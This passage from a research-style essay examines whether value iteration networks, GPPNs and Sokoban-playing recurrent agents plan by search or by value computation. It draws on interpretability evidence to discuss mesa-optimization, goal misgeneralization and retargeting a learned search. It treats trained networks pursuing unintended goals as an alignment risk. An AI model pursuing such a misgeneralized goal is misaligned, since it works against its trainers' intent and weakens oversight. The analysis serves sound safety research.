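Silver and Barreto (2022) give a more formal version of this view in *Simulation-based Search*. They describe planning with two kinds of operator, which act on a table of values and a policy. An evaluation operator e moves the values closer to what the current policy would really achieve. An improvement operator i produces a better policy, for example by switching to the actions that look best according to the values. Different patterns of the two give different algorithms:

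$$\text{value iteration: } (e\,i)^n \qquad\qquad \text{policy iteration: } (i\,e^{\infty})^n$$

The operators apply from right to left, and the ∞ stands for policy iteration's complete evaluation of each policy.

An operator can also update one state at a time. Under the conditions Silver and Barreto set out, these updates approach an optimal policy in any order, as long as every state and action keeps recurring. Silver and Barreto call the choice of order "search control". Depth-first search updates the states below a given state first, so their values are accurate when it uses them to update that state. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures from the current position and updates values along the way. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, combines this kind of search with neural networks that estimate the values and suggest moves.

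This account weakens the objection that value iteration can't be search because it never produces an explicit plan. Silver and Barreto note that Monte Carlo tree search, like value iteration, doesn't represent its policy explicitly, yet it is one of the clearest examples of search.

Sutton and Barto reach a similar conclusion by starting from search. Looking further ahead usually gives better moves, but a tree search can consist entirely of one-step updates. They therefore attribute the benefit to concentrating many ordinary updates on the states that might follow the current one, rather than to any special kind of deep update.

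The operators do allow one fairly sharp distinction, between algorithms that compare actions and algorithms that don't. A sequence of only evaluation operators computes the value of a fixed policy without comparing actions, and the previous section showed that this amounts to solving linear equations. Adding the improvement operator introduces a choice among actions. Every algorithm on the continuum between value iteration and A\* compares alternatives, so that continuum doesn't show that comparing shades gradually into not comparing.

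### Problems too large to list

A gradual change between two things doesn't make them the same, and full sweeps have a severe practical limit because they need a list of every state. *Asynchronous Dynamic Programming*, a section of the first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of backgammon, where a single sweep at a million updates a second would take more than a thousand years.

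Chess and Go also have far too many positions for a program to store a value for each one. Sutton and Barto point out that a chess program can still easily store values for the millions of positions it reaches while looking ahead from one position. For Go, they credit Monte Carlo tree search with most of the progress from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. Choosing which positions to examine made these games manageable, so it does much more than avoid a few useless updates.

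Selective updating helps more on larger problems. Another of Sutton and Barto's experiments used randomly generated problems to compare planning by updating all states evenly with planning by following simulated trips from the start. With 1,000 states, following trips gave better plans at first but fell behind later, because the trips kept returning to states whose values were already correct. With 10,000 states and only one possible outcome per action, the advantage of following trips was large and lasted much longer.

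According to *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020), dynamic programming stores a global solution, which covers the whole problem, while most planning research has looked for local solutions that begin at a particular state. It would be reasonable to reserve the word "search" for local methods, and the distinction affects which problems a planner can solve.

Problem size wouldn't separate Bellman updates from search. It separates exhaustive methods from selective ones, and there are search algorithms of both kinds. Brute-force enumeration of complete plans counts as search but would be hopeless at chess. RTDP performs the same update as value iteration without ever needing a complete list of states. Schmalz and Trevizan, like Bonet and Hansen, class value iteration as blind search.

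Even full sweeps do not always have to list states individually. Bonet and Hansen describe symbolic versions of value iteration that exploit regularities in a problem to update whole sets of states together. This can make full sweeps practical for much larger problems, though only where many states behave alike.

Planning networks such as the VIN and GPPN update every cell of their map on every iteration, so they have no search control and need a place to store each state. In the Wikipedia experiment, Tamar and colleagues had selected the VIN's reduced graph in advance. This doesn't rule these networks out as optimizers under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require a system to choose what it examines. But such a network can't solve a problem as large as chess by updating every position. It would need a much smaller description of the problem or a way to decide which positions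 to consider.

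## What the trained networks compute

A VIN can carry out value iteration, but training may produce some other computation that gives equally good moves. The learned computation is even less certain for the GPPN, which has no maximum over actions, and for networks that nobody designed to plan. Success rates alone aren't enough to identify it. Better evidence comes from looking at the numbers inside a trained network, or from changing them and seeing how its behaviour changes.

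### Value maps and shared weights

Tamar and colleagues plotted the value map that a trained VIN computed for a sample maze. The values rose along routes around the obstacles and peaked at the goal. An agent could reach the goal by always moving to the neighboring cell with the highest value, as it could with values computed by value iteration. The network spreads information about the goal in a useful form. But breadth-first search would produce a similar map, as would any rule that gives higher values to cells closer to the goal.

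The VIN's weights provide another clue. Like value iteration, a VIN repeats one update K times. Tamar and colleagues also trained a version with separate weights for each iteration. On their 16×16 maps K was 20, so this version could still learn value iteration, but only by learning the same update 20 times over. It reached the goal less often on new maps:

| Training data used | Shared weights | Separate weights |
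|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

With all the training data, both versions disagreed with the expert's move 5% of the time, but the version with separate weights failed on 4.4% of maps and the ordinary VIN on 0.7%. Repeating a single update evidently suits the task, especially when examples are scarce. Any algorithm that repeats a fixed local rule should benefit from shared weights in the same way, so these results don't show which update the network learned.

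### Walls that the network can enter

A VIN's kernel can't block moves into walls, so the network penalizes them instead. It therefore can't be running value iteration on the maze's true transitions, but it could be running value iteration on a slightly different problem in which those moves are allowed at a penalty.

*Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes this substitute problem. Every wall becomes a trap that the agent can enter, with a reward of minus infinity. An agent that pushes against a wall stays where it is in the original maze but falls into the trap in the substitute. Neither is ever worth doing, so the best routes are the same. In the 3×3 grid, value iteration gives every open cell the same value in both versions, including a cost of 6 for the start.

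The penalties in a trained VIN are finite, so the two problems match only if every penalty outweighs the detour it is meant to enforce. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked whether, in each state, every valid move scored higher than every move into a wall. The check failed in 24.6% of states, compared with 1.6% for Ishida's own planner, CALVIN, which has a separate component that predicts which moves are available.

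The 24.6% is not a collision rate, because ranking an invalid move above a valid one does not cause a collision if some other valid move has the highest score. Exact value iteration on the original maze can also fail the test. In the 3×3 grid, the cell above the start has a value of 5. Pushing against the wall there costs 1 and leaves the agent in place, for a total of 6, while the valid move down to the start has a total of 7. The invalid move therefore ranks above the valid one. Exact value iteration on the substitute problem with infinite penalties would pass. The test mainly measures how well the VIN has learned its wall penalties.

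In the same experiment, the VIN's agents often got stuck at false peaks in the value map, away from the goal, which is harder to reconcile with value iteration. Exact values have no false peaks when every move carries the same penalty, since any cell with a route to the goal has a neighbour that is one move closer. Ishida attributes the false peaks to values that spread through walls from places the agent can't reach directly. So the trained network had not found the correct values in those mazes, even though its value map may look convincing in an easier one.

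### Replacing the maximum

The GPPN provides a different kind of test. If building in the maximum over actions helps a network learn to plan, a network without it should do worse, especially with few training examples. Lee and colleagues tried this on 15×15 mazes with two kinds of movement. In four-direction mazes, the agent can move up, down, left or right. In differential-drive mazes, it can move forward or turn 90 degrees to either side. The figures are the percentage of starting states from which each network found an optimal path, using the best settings for each:

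| Training mazes | VIN, four directions | GPPN, four directions | VIN, differential drive | GPPN, differential drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| 25,000 | 93.9 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| 100,000 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

The GPPN did better throughout. In four-direction mazes, its lead was largest with the least data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In differential-drive mazes, its lead was small and grew slightly with more data.

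These scores show that a network can plan well without a built-in maximum. The GPPN may still compute values, because an LSTM could learn to approximate a maximum. The scores also don't show that a built-in maximum is a bad idea in itself. Lee and colleagues point out that the VIN is harder to train, which may hide any advantage from its structure.

With an 11×11 kernel, the GPPN scored 93.0% at five iterations and 97.7% at ten. The latter is higher than the best VIN score at any number of iterations that Lee and colleagues tried. The GPPN can't be doing this with one-step Bellman updates, because five of those would carry information only five cells. A wide kernel can carry information across several cells in one iteration, but the network then has to account for any walls between them. It might store the local layout in its hidden state, or rely on approximations that usually work in mazes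 of this kind. The experiment measured only the resulting paths, so either is possible.

The VIN can use the same shortcut. With five iterations, switching from a 3×3 to an 11×11 kernel raised its score from 55.6% to 86.6%. So keeping the maximum over channels doesn't guarantee that each iteration looks only one move ahead.

### A network that could run the exact algorithm

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a network that could represent value iteration exactly would learn it. They built Hyper-VIN, a variant of the VIN in which an additional network takes the maze as input and produces a separate kernel for every cell. These kernels can block moves into walls, so the walls don't need penalties. If Hyper-VIN learned value iteration, it should do at least as well as the algorithm itself.

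They trained each network seven times and compared the average results with exact value iteration. The table shows the percentage of states from which each planner found an optimal path, and the percentage from which it reached the goal by any path:

| Planner | Four directions, optimal | Four directions, reached goal | Differential drive, optimal | Differential drive, reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
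| Hyper-VIN | 75.1 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 94.8 |
| VIN | 85.8 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Exact value iteration | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| GPPN | 98.9 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

Hyper-VIN did worse than both the exact algorithm and the ordinary VIN on optimal paths. Its four-direction results had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points between runs, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to train. A network that can represent an algorithm therefore won't necessarily learn it. The later DT-VIN also uses separate kernels and solves much larger mazes, so separate kernels don't inherently make training this difficult. Because of memory limits, Lee and colleagues halved the size of every network's hidden layer in this comparison, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in their main experiments.

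It may seem odd that exact value iteration scored less than 100%, since it always finds optimal paths if it runs for long enough. The likely reason is that it stopped early. Lee and colleagues report using K = 20 for all the models in this comparison. If that includes the exact algorithm, it had no information about the goal in states more than 20 moves away. They don't explain the scores themselves, so this is an inference, but two details support it:

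- Exact value iteration found an optimal path from every state where it reached the goal at all. This is the expected pattern if the nearer states have correct values and the farther ones have no useful information. A network with slightly wrong values would often arrive by a longer path, as Hyper-VIN did in the differential-drive mazes.
- Its score was lower for differential drive, where each turn takes a move of its own and more states are therefore over 20 moves from the goal.

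If this explanation is correct, the GPPN's 98.9% shows that it made more progress in 20 iterations than the exact algorithm did in 20 sweeps, not that it plans better than value iteration run to completion. This is unsurprising given the GPPN's 11×11 kernel, but the VIN, with only a 3×3 kernel, also beat the exact algorithm on differential drive, by 97.8% to 85.1%.

A possible reason is that the networks solve a more compact problem. Ishida notes that Lee and colleagues handled rotation by applying a final layer to a map of positions, instead of planning over every combination of position and direction. Information could then get around a corner without an extra iteration for the turn. A 3×3 kernel also includes the diagonal neighbours, so one iteration can cover a distance that takes the agent several moves. The VIN may still be propagating something like values, but not at the same rate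 as exact value iteration. Lee and colleagues examined its weights and rewards but found no clear explanation for why it did so well on these mazes.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

More direct evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

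The best-studied agents use an architecture called the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which resembles the GPPN. Each square has its own LSTM state, and each update reads the states in a 3×3 patch around that square. The usual version has three layers, runs through them three times before every move, and carries its state over from one move to the next. The DRC has no built-in planning module or model of the game, and it learns only from rewards.

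Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans inside a trained DRC agent. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction.

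The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the original board, so the network had computed this information rather than just passing on its input. It stored the information mostly at the square it described, since a probe that read the activity at one square did almost as well as one that read the surrounding 3×3 patch. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

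The routes grew over time, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, often several at once. In some cases the agent first represented a direct route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate during the wait. Bush and colleagues say the process resembles a parallel bidirectional search.

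A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one that the agent would normally ignore. They altered the agent's internal state to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to indicate the first move of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

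| What the intervention changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random changes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random changes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The representations therefore affected what the agent did over a whole level, not just its next move. This is stronger evidence of planning than a high score, but it doesn't show how the network builds the routes.

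### How the routes grow

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied the weights of another DRC agent to answer that question. The plan could be read without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of routes. If the channel for pushing a box right is active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Other channels store the agent's own movements or combine several directions.

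To test whether these channels mattered, the researchers erased what each one had carried over from the previous update, but let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced the rate by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

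The network builds a route in four steps:

1. Its first layers activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Its kernels extend each piece of route to neighbouring squares, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Continuing straight has larger weights than turning, so the network tends to turn only when it has to.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a blocked route and cancels it.
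4. Where routes in different directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

The third step works as a form of backtracking. In one 20×20 level, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. Negative activity spread back from the wall to an earlier junction, and the network then extended a different branch from there, which led to the solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at the wall positive, the network kept the failed route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this kind of intervention on cases from 512 levels. It kept the neighbouring part of the route active 85.1% of the time in channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, and 48.9% of the time in channels for nearer moves. The rate is possibly lower for nearer moves because negative activity in those channels has other uses, such as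 suppressing competing routes.

Information about routes mostly spreads locally, because each 3×3 convolution can extend a route by only one square. The network applies nine layers of computation before each move, so routes can still grow some distance between moves. On one 20×20 level, they extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. But the network also takes the mean and maximum of its activity over the whole board and feeds the results into its next update. This lets it share some information, including the next action, with every square at once.

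The activity that represents a route also weakens with distance. The agent trained on 10×10 boards, including the outer wall, and could solve a zig-zag level only up to 15×15. On larger versions, the activity died out before the two ends of the route met. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the fix followed from it. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same main components in four other networks they trained from different random starting weights.

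In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied newer Sokoban agents that pass through their layers only once per move. They used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to compare how plans develop in a two-layer and a four-layer agent. At first the four-layer agent had a more complete plan of its future movements, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two agents played almost equally well. A plan can therefore keep growing while the agent acts. This fits a process that extends routes a little with each update, but many other gradual computations would show the same pattern.

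### Routes or values

The Sokoban network's path channels look a little like a table of action values. Each square has a separate number for each direction, and the strongest direction is selected, much as a Bellman update keeps the best action. Targets produce positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and both spread through neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues note these similarities, but they also found that the strength of the path channels doesn't reflect the game's penalty of 0.1 per step. With that penalty, a correct value should be lower at the start of a longer route.

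The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level where a box could reach its target by a route of length 7 or one of length 13. They edited the network's state so that it began with all but two squares of each route in place. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activity. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short route.

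In value iteration, a misleading initial table can favour a longer route during the early sweeps, but later sweeps correct the values, so the method always settles on the shorter route. In the Sokoban network, the first strong route suppresses the others, and no later update compares their lengths. The two methods usually agree in ordinary levels because the shorter route is also the first to connect, and the difference appeared only with an artificial starting state.

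Unlike value iteration, the Sokoban network explicitly represents routes, sometimes two for the same box, and then keeps one. It therefore comes closer to search in Vendrov's sense, which requires evaluating several candidates, even though it uses a similar kind of local update. The match is imperfect because the network selects routes by the strength of their activity, not by their cost. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain some of its behavior, such as when it switches between boxes or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

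### Tests that tell local rules apart

Other local methods can solve mazes. One is dead-end filling, which closes any open cell that has only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal. Repeating this removes every dead end, so in a maze with no loops, only the route is left. Like a Bellman update, the rule uses only neighbouring cells, but it never computes a distance or a value.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes CRAM, a small model whose cells repeatedly adjust to their neighbours until they settle. On mazes with a single solution, it started with every cell open and learned to fill in the dead ends until only the solution remained. Dead-end filling isn't enough for mazes with many possible routes, where the task is to find a shortest one. CRAM solved none of these until the researchers added a hidden layer that could store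 distances, and then it solved 99.9%. The hidden layer came to resemble a map of each cell's distance to the goal, which a second stage used to pick out a path. Very similar models can therefore learn quite different rules, depending on the maze.

Value iteration and dead-end filling could lead to the same route, but the order in which cells change is one way to tell them apart. On the 3×3 grid with the 100-cell dead-end corridor, value iteration gives the corridor cell next to the start a value on the 7th sweep and the cell at the far end a value on the 106th. Dead-end filling goes in the opposite direction, closing the far end first and reaching the cell next to the start on the 100th step.

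The numbers that remain at the end also differ, as does the effect of giving one route a head start:

| Test | Value iteration | Dead-end filling | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do changes begin? | At the goal | At the ends of dead ends | Mainly at boxes and targets |
| What does a cell off the chosen route hold at the end? | Its cost to the goal | A mark that it is closed | Usually little or no route activity |
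| Can a head start make a longer route win? | Not after enough sweeps | Not applicable | Yes |

Observing which parts of a maze a network reads is less informative. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent network that views an image of a 39×39 maze and revises its proposed route over 50 internal steps. The network got the whole route right on 61.6% of new mazes, compared with 37.4% for an earlier network of the same kind. Its attention, a measure of which parts of the image it is using, moved along a path through the maze as it predicted the moves. The network might be working out the route piece by piece, but its attention could also follow the best path if it had already computed a value for every cell and was reading out the answer.

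Changing the cost of a single cell would be a more demanding test, because it distinguishes values from step counts. In the 3×3 grid, suppose entering the top middle cell costs 3 instead of 1. The values of the three cells whose path to the goal runs through it should rise from 4, 5 and 6 to 6, 7 and 8, while the others stay the same. A network that only counts steps would leave every number unchanged. In the mazes that Lee and colleagues used, every move had the same cost, so their results can't show whether the networks compute values or count steps.

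For the GPPN, the clearest test would be to look for a cost in every cell's hidden state, including cells far from the best route, and to check whether these costs change in the right order and by the right amounts. Researchers would then need to alter a stored cost and see whether the moves changed accordingly. This last step matters because probes also pick up activity that merely accompanies the plan, as Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from their work on Sokoban. When they tried to redirect the agent's next action, editing the agent-movement channels directly worked 53.2% of the time, but using a probe for the agent's movements worked only 20.7% of the time.

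## Whether these networks have an explicit, replaceable objective

Finding route costs inside a network would show that it computes values, but Hubinger and colleagues also ask whether an optimizer explicitly represents the objective it uses to score its options. Their definition breaks down into four questions, and the answers differ between the VIN and the GPPN:

| Question | VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|
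| Is there a space of options? | Yes, the channels in each cell | None visible before the final choice of move |
| What are the options? | Moves, if training gave the channels that meaning | Unknown |
| Does anything pick the high scorers? | Yes, a maximum over channels on every iteration | Only the final choice of move, as far as anyone knows |
| Is the objective explicit? | Mostly, in the reward map | Not in any known place |

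The VIN meets the last condition most clearly, because anyone can plot its reward map for a maze and see which cell has the high number. The map holds most of the objective, but the kernels determine how much later rewards count. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* separates an agent's goals (roughly, the reward function) from its capabilities (roughly, an understanding of how the environment works). The VIN's reward map mixes the two, since its wall penalties make up for kernels that can't represent walls.

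It is less clear that the VIN searches. It does take a maximum over its channels, but the channels need not stand for real moves, and the false peaks that Ishida found show that the scores can be wrong. If the channels do act as moves, the network compares actions much as value iteration does. Finding an objective in a trained VIN is therefore easier than establishing what the network is searching through.

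The GPPN's input includes a map that marks the goal, but the marked cell is not an objective function, because a network trained to avoid that cell could take the same input. Nobody has located what in the GPPN's weights makes the marked cell a place to reach. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system uses internally from its "behavioral objective", the one its behaviour appears to pursue. The GPPN clearly has a behavioral objective, which is to reach the marked cell by a short path, but this is not evidence of an internal one, since even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective.

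### Moving the goal

A retargetable planner should produce a competent plan for a new goal when nothing else changes. In the 3×3 grid, suppose the goal moves from the bottom right to the top left. The same update gives these costs:

| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new goal) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | wall | 3 |
| 2 (start) | wall | 4 (old goal) |

An agent in the top right cell used to go down but now goes left, because the cell to the left has a value of 1 and the cell below has a value of 3. The start would be a poor place to run this test, since the old route from there already passes through the top left cell.

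Starting again from infinity, the table takes four sweeps to become correct. If the other cells keep their old values instead, an agent in the top right cell still goes down before the first sweep. The two moves tie after one sweep, and the agent goes left after two. The procedure therefore has a replaceable objective, but a finished table does not.

VINs and GPPNs ordinarily retarget when the goal in their input changes. Tamar and colleagues tested the VIN on maps with random goals, so its high success rate covers many destinations. The GPPN also handles new goal positions, although nobody has found an explicit objective inside it. Successful retargeting through the input is therefore weak evidence of an explicit objective.

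Someone could also try to retarget a VIN by moving the high number in its internal reward map to another cell. If the network plans as intended, the agent should go to that cell. The GPPN's hidden state has no known equivalent of this map.

### Goals in the input and goals in the weights

A VIN gets the position of its goal from each new map, but the rule that turns the map into rewards is in its weights. This rule matters for inner misalignment, a mismatch between the training objective and the one the trained network pursues. Moving the goal marker can't reveal such a mismatch if everything associated with the marker in training moves with it.

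Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. A VIN trained on pictures of these mazes could assign high reward to doors or to red things, and its planning module would then find a good route to whichever it rewarded. Plotting the reward map for a single maze with blue doors and red objects could show whether it had rewarded the wrong one before the agent took a step.

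The risk of such mistakes depends on how much of the objective the network has to learn. Lee and colleagues gave their networks a separate goal map even in experiments with the video game Doom, where the networks had to infer the positions of walls from first-person images, so there was little room to learn the wrong destination. The VIN that planned routes on Mars had to learn from photographs which terrain to avoid. If steep slopes had always been in shadow, it might have learned to avoid shadows instead. In the Wikipedia test, Tamar and colleagues designed much of the objective themselves. They defined the reward for a page as a weighted measure of its similarity to the query, with weights that training could adjust.

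*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studied an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right region of the maze during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Eleven of the network's channels tracked the position of the cheese, and editing a single activation in one of them could send the agent to a place the researchers chose. This worked less well for places far from the path to the corner. The edit changed the goal that came from the network's input, but the attraction to the corner, which was in its weights, remained.

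Learned goals can also survive further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

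The agents had largely consistent preferences between objects, though nothing in this training required them to. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. The experiment shows that the weights of ordinary convolutional networks without a planning module can hold fairly stable goals that nobody intended, but it doesn't show whether these networks searched.

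### Retargeting a search that training produced

If a trained network did contain a search with a separate objective, people might be able to replace the objective. This is the proposal in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), often known as "retarget the search". It has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of something suitable to aim at, such as what the user intends.
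2. Find its general-purpose search process.
3. Set the target of the search to that concept.

Wentworth argues that replacing a network's internal objective would completely remove the inner alignment problem, because people would set the objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also assumes that the network has a suitable concept to use as the target and a search process whose target can be changed.

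A VIN makes the third step look easy because its designers gave it a separate reward map. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the step would be as easy in capable systems. He argued that search takes a lot of computation and training favours efficiency, so a system might spend most of its computation deciding which ten plans to generate, and then compare only those. Changing how it compares them would achieve little, because all ten plans would still be for the old goal.

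Shah also pointed out that a heuristic for A\* depends on the goal, so changing the goal means changing the heuristic. Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for new goals. For example, ignoring the walls in a maze gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate for any pair of start and end points. Another commenter said that if the chess program Stockfish had the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible, its stored endgame results would be useless, and so would its learned shortcuts for judging whether a move leads to a win.

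Value iteration avoids this difficulty if it starts with no estimates and updates every state, but that isn't practical for a problem as large as chess. Planners for such problems need shortcuts, and some will be specific to a goal. The ease of retargeting a small grid planner is therefore poor evidence that a powerful planner would be easy to retarget.

Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they had different kinds of system in mind. Shah had pictured a network that runs one search for one fixed goal, so training would probably build that goal into its shortcuts. Wentworth had in mind a search that the system calls repeatedly on different subproblems, as a person uses the same problem-solving ability for many tasks. Retargeting that system would mean changing only the target of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and saw no strong reason why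 retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to rely more on knowledge of their training tasks and less on search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and predicts that networks will contain a messy mixture of heuristics and fragments of search rather than a separate search module. The mixture would resemble what a chess grandmaster uses with one second to move. One reason is that an ordinary feed-forward network can't reuse a layer, so it would have to store many copies of a repeated step. The post predicts that networks trained on small optimization problems won't rediscover dynamic programming, and that maze solvers will also use heuristics. A commenter disagreed and expected a network to learn the dynamic programming solution if it had enough layers for the problem.

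This argument is much weaker for the VIN and the GPPN because they reuse their update. The post says its arguments would need rethinking for more recurrent networks. The Sokoban network is also recurrent, and it learned to extend routes by repeating a local rule.

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports mixed results from an attempt to retarget a network with about five million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researcher used probes to look in the network's activity for the agent's current goal, such as the next item it would collect. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's own description of the scene. Editing the network's activity along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

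Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well on the new task as the trained copy. The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes for particular goals rather than a general planner with a replaceable target. The simple version of retargeting failed on this agent, though the probes may have missed a goal stored in a more complicated form.

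### Whether the definition is too narrow

An agent that acts only on reflexes could still pursue a harmful goal. Matthew Barnett made this criticism of the 2019 definition in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), using a game with chests and keys. Collecting keys helps earn reward in training, so a network might learn to go to the nearest key. It could do this by following walls until a key comes into view, then moving towards it. The only selection would be picking the highest-scoring move at the output. The network wouldn't be an optimizer under the definition, but it could still collect keys when it should be doing something else.

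Barnett also argued that the definition excludes humans, its authors' main example of mesa-optimizers, because people usually consider only a few alternatives and a consistent objective would be very hard to extract from a brain. Barnett takes an "explicit" objective to be one that an observer could easily extract. The VIN's reward map is easy to extract, so a small maze planner would fit the definition better than a person does.

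One reply was that a system can be dangerous even if it searches only some of the time. To a guard, a prisoner who spends an hour a day planning an escape is much more like one who plans all day than one who never plans, even if he behaves normally for the other 23 hours. Hubinger replied that the most worrying models probably search internally at least as much as humans do, but was uncertain. If they do, researchers might be able to separate a model into parts and inspect its objective.

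Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the reward used to train it. Shah similarly thought people should focus on systems whose behaviour can be understood as pursuing a wrong goal, whether or not they contain an explicit search and objective.

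This broader view is better for deciding which systems to worry about. If a GPPN and a VIN both learned to head for red things instead of doors, they would cause the same trouble, whatever the GPPN's hidden state contained. Failing to find an explicit objective is therefore no reason to think a network is safe. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to do about a network that has learned the wrong goal. Researchers could look for the mistake in the VIN's reward map, but for the GPPN they would have to rely on behavioural tests or first discover how it represents its goal.

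### Built-in and learned planners

Hubinger and colleagues raise two safety concerns about mesa-optimizers, that training might produce one unintentionally and that it might have the wrong objective. The VIN is relevant to the second concern because it learns the rule that assigns rewards. It provides little evidence about the first, because Tamar and colleagues chose the repeated update, the maximum over channels and the number of iterations, and training only set the weights.

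The 2019 paper makes the same distinction with TreeQN, which it calls an optimizer "by design", and suggests that a less specialized network could learn a similar algorithm. The VIN shows that a neural network can contain a planner with a readable objective, but not that training tends to create one. Hyper-VIN could represent exact value iteration but performed worse than it, which is a reason not to assume that training tends to create such planners.

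The Sokoban network is better evidence that planning can emerge, because it had no built-in planner and learned only from rewards. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) connects this work to mesa-optimization and the risk that a network's internal objectives diverge from its training objective. But later work on the network found competing routes and no values that reflected the penalty for each step. The evidence that the network makes plans is much stronger than the evidence that it scores them against an explicit objective.

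The GPPN is an intermediate case. Lee and colleagues built in a repeated local update and left training to determine what it computes. If the trained network turned out to store route costs in its hidden states and compare them, that would be evidence that training can produce something like value iteration without a built-in maximum. However, this evidence would come from a network designed to pass information between neighbouring cells and trained only to find paths.
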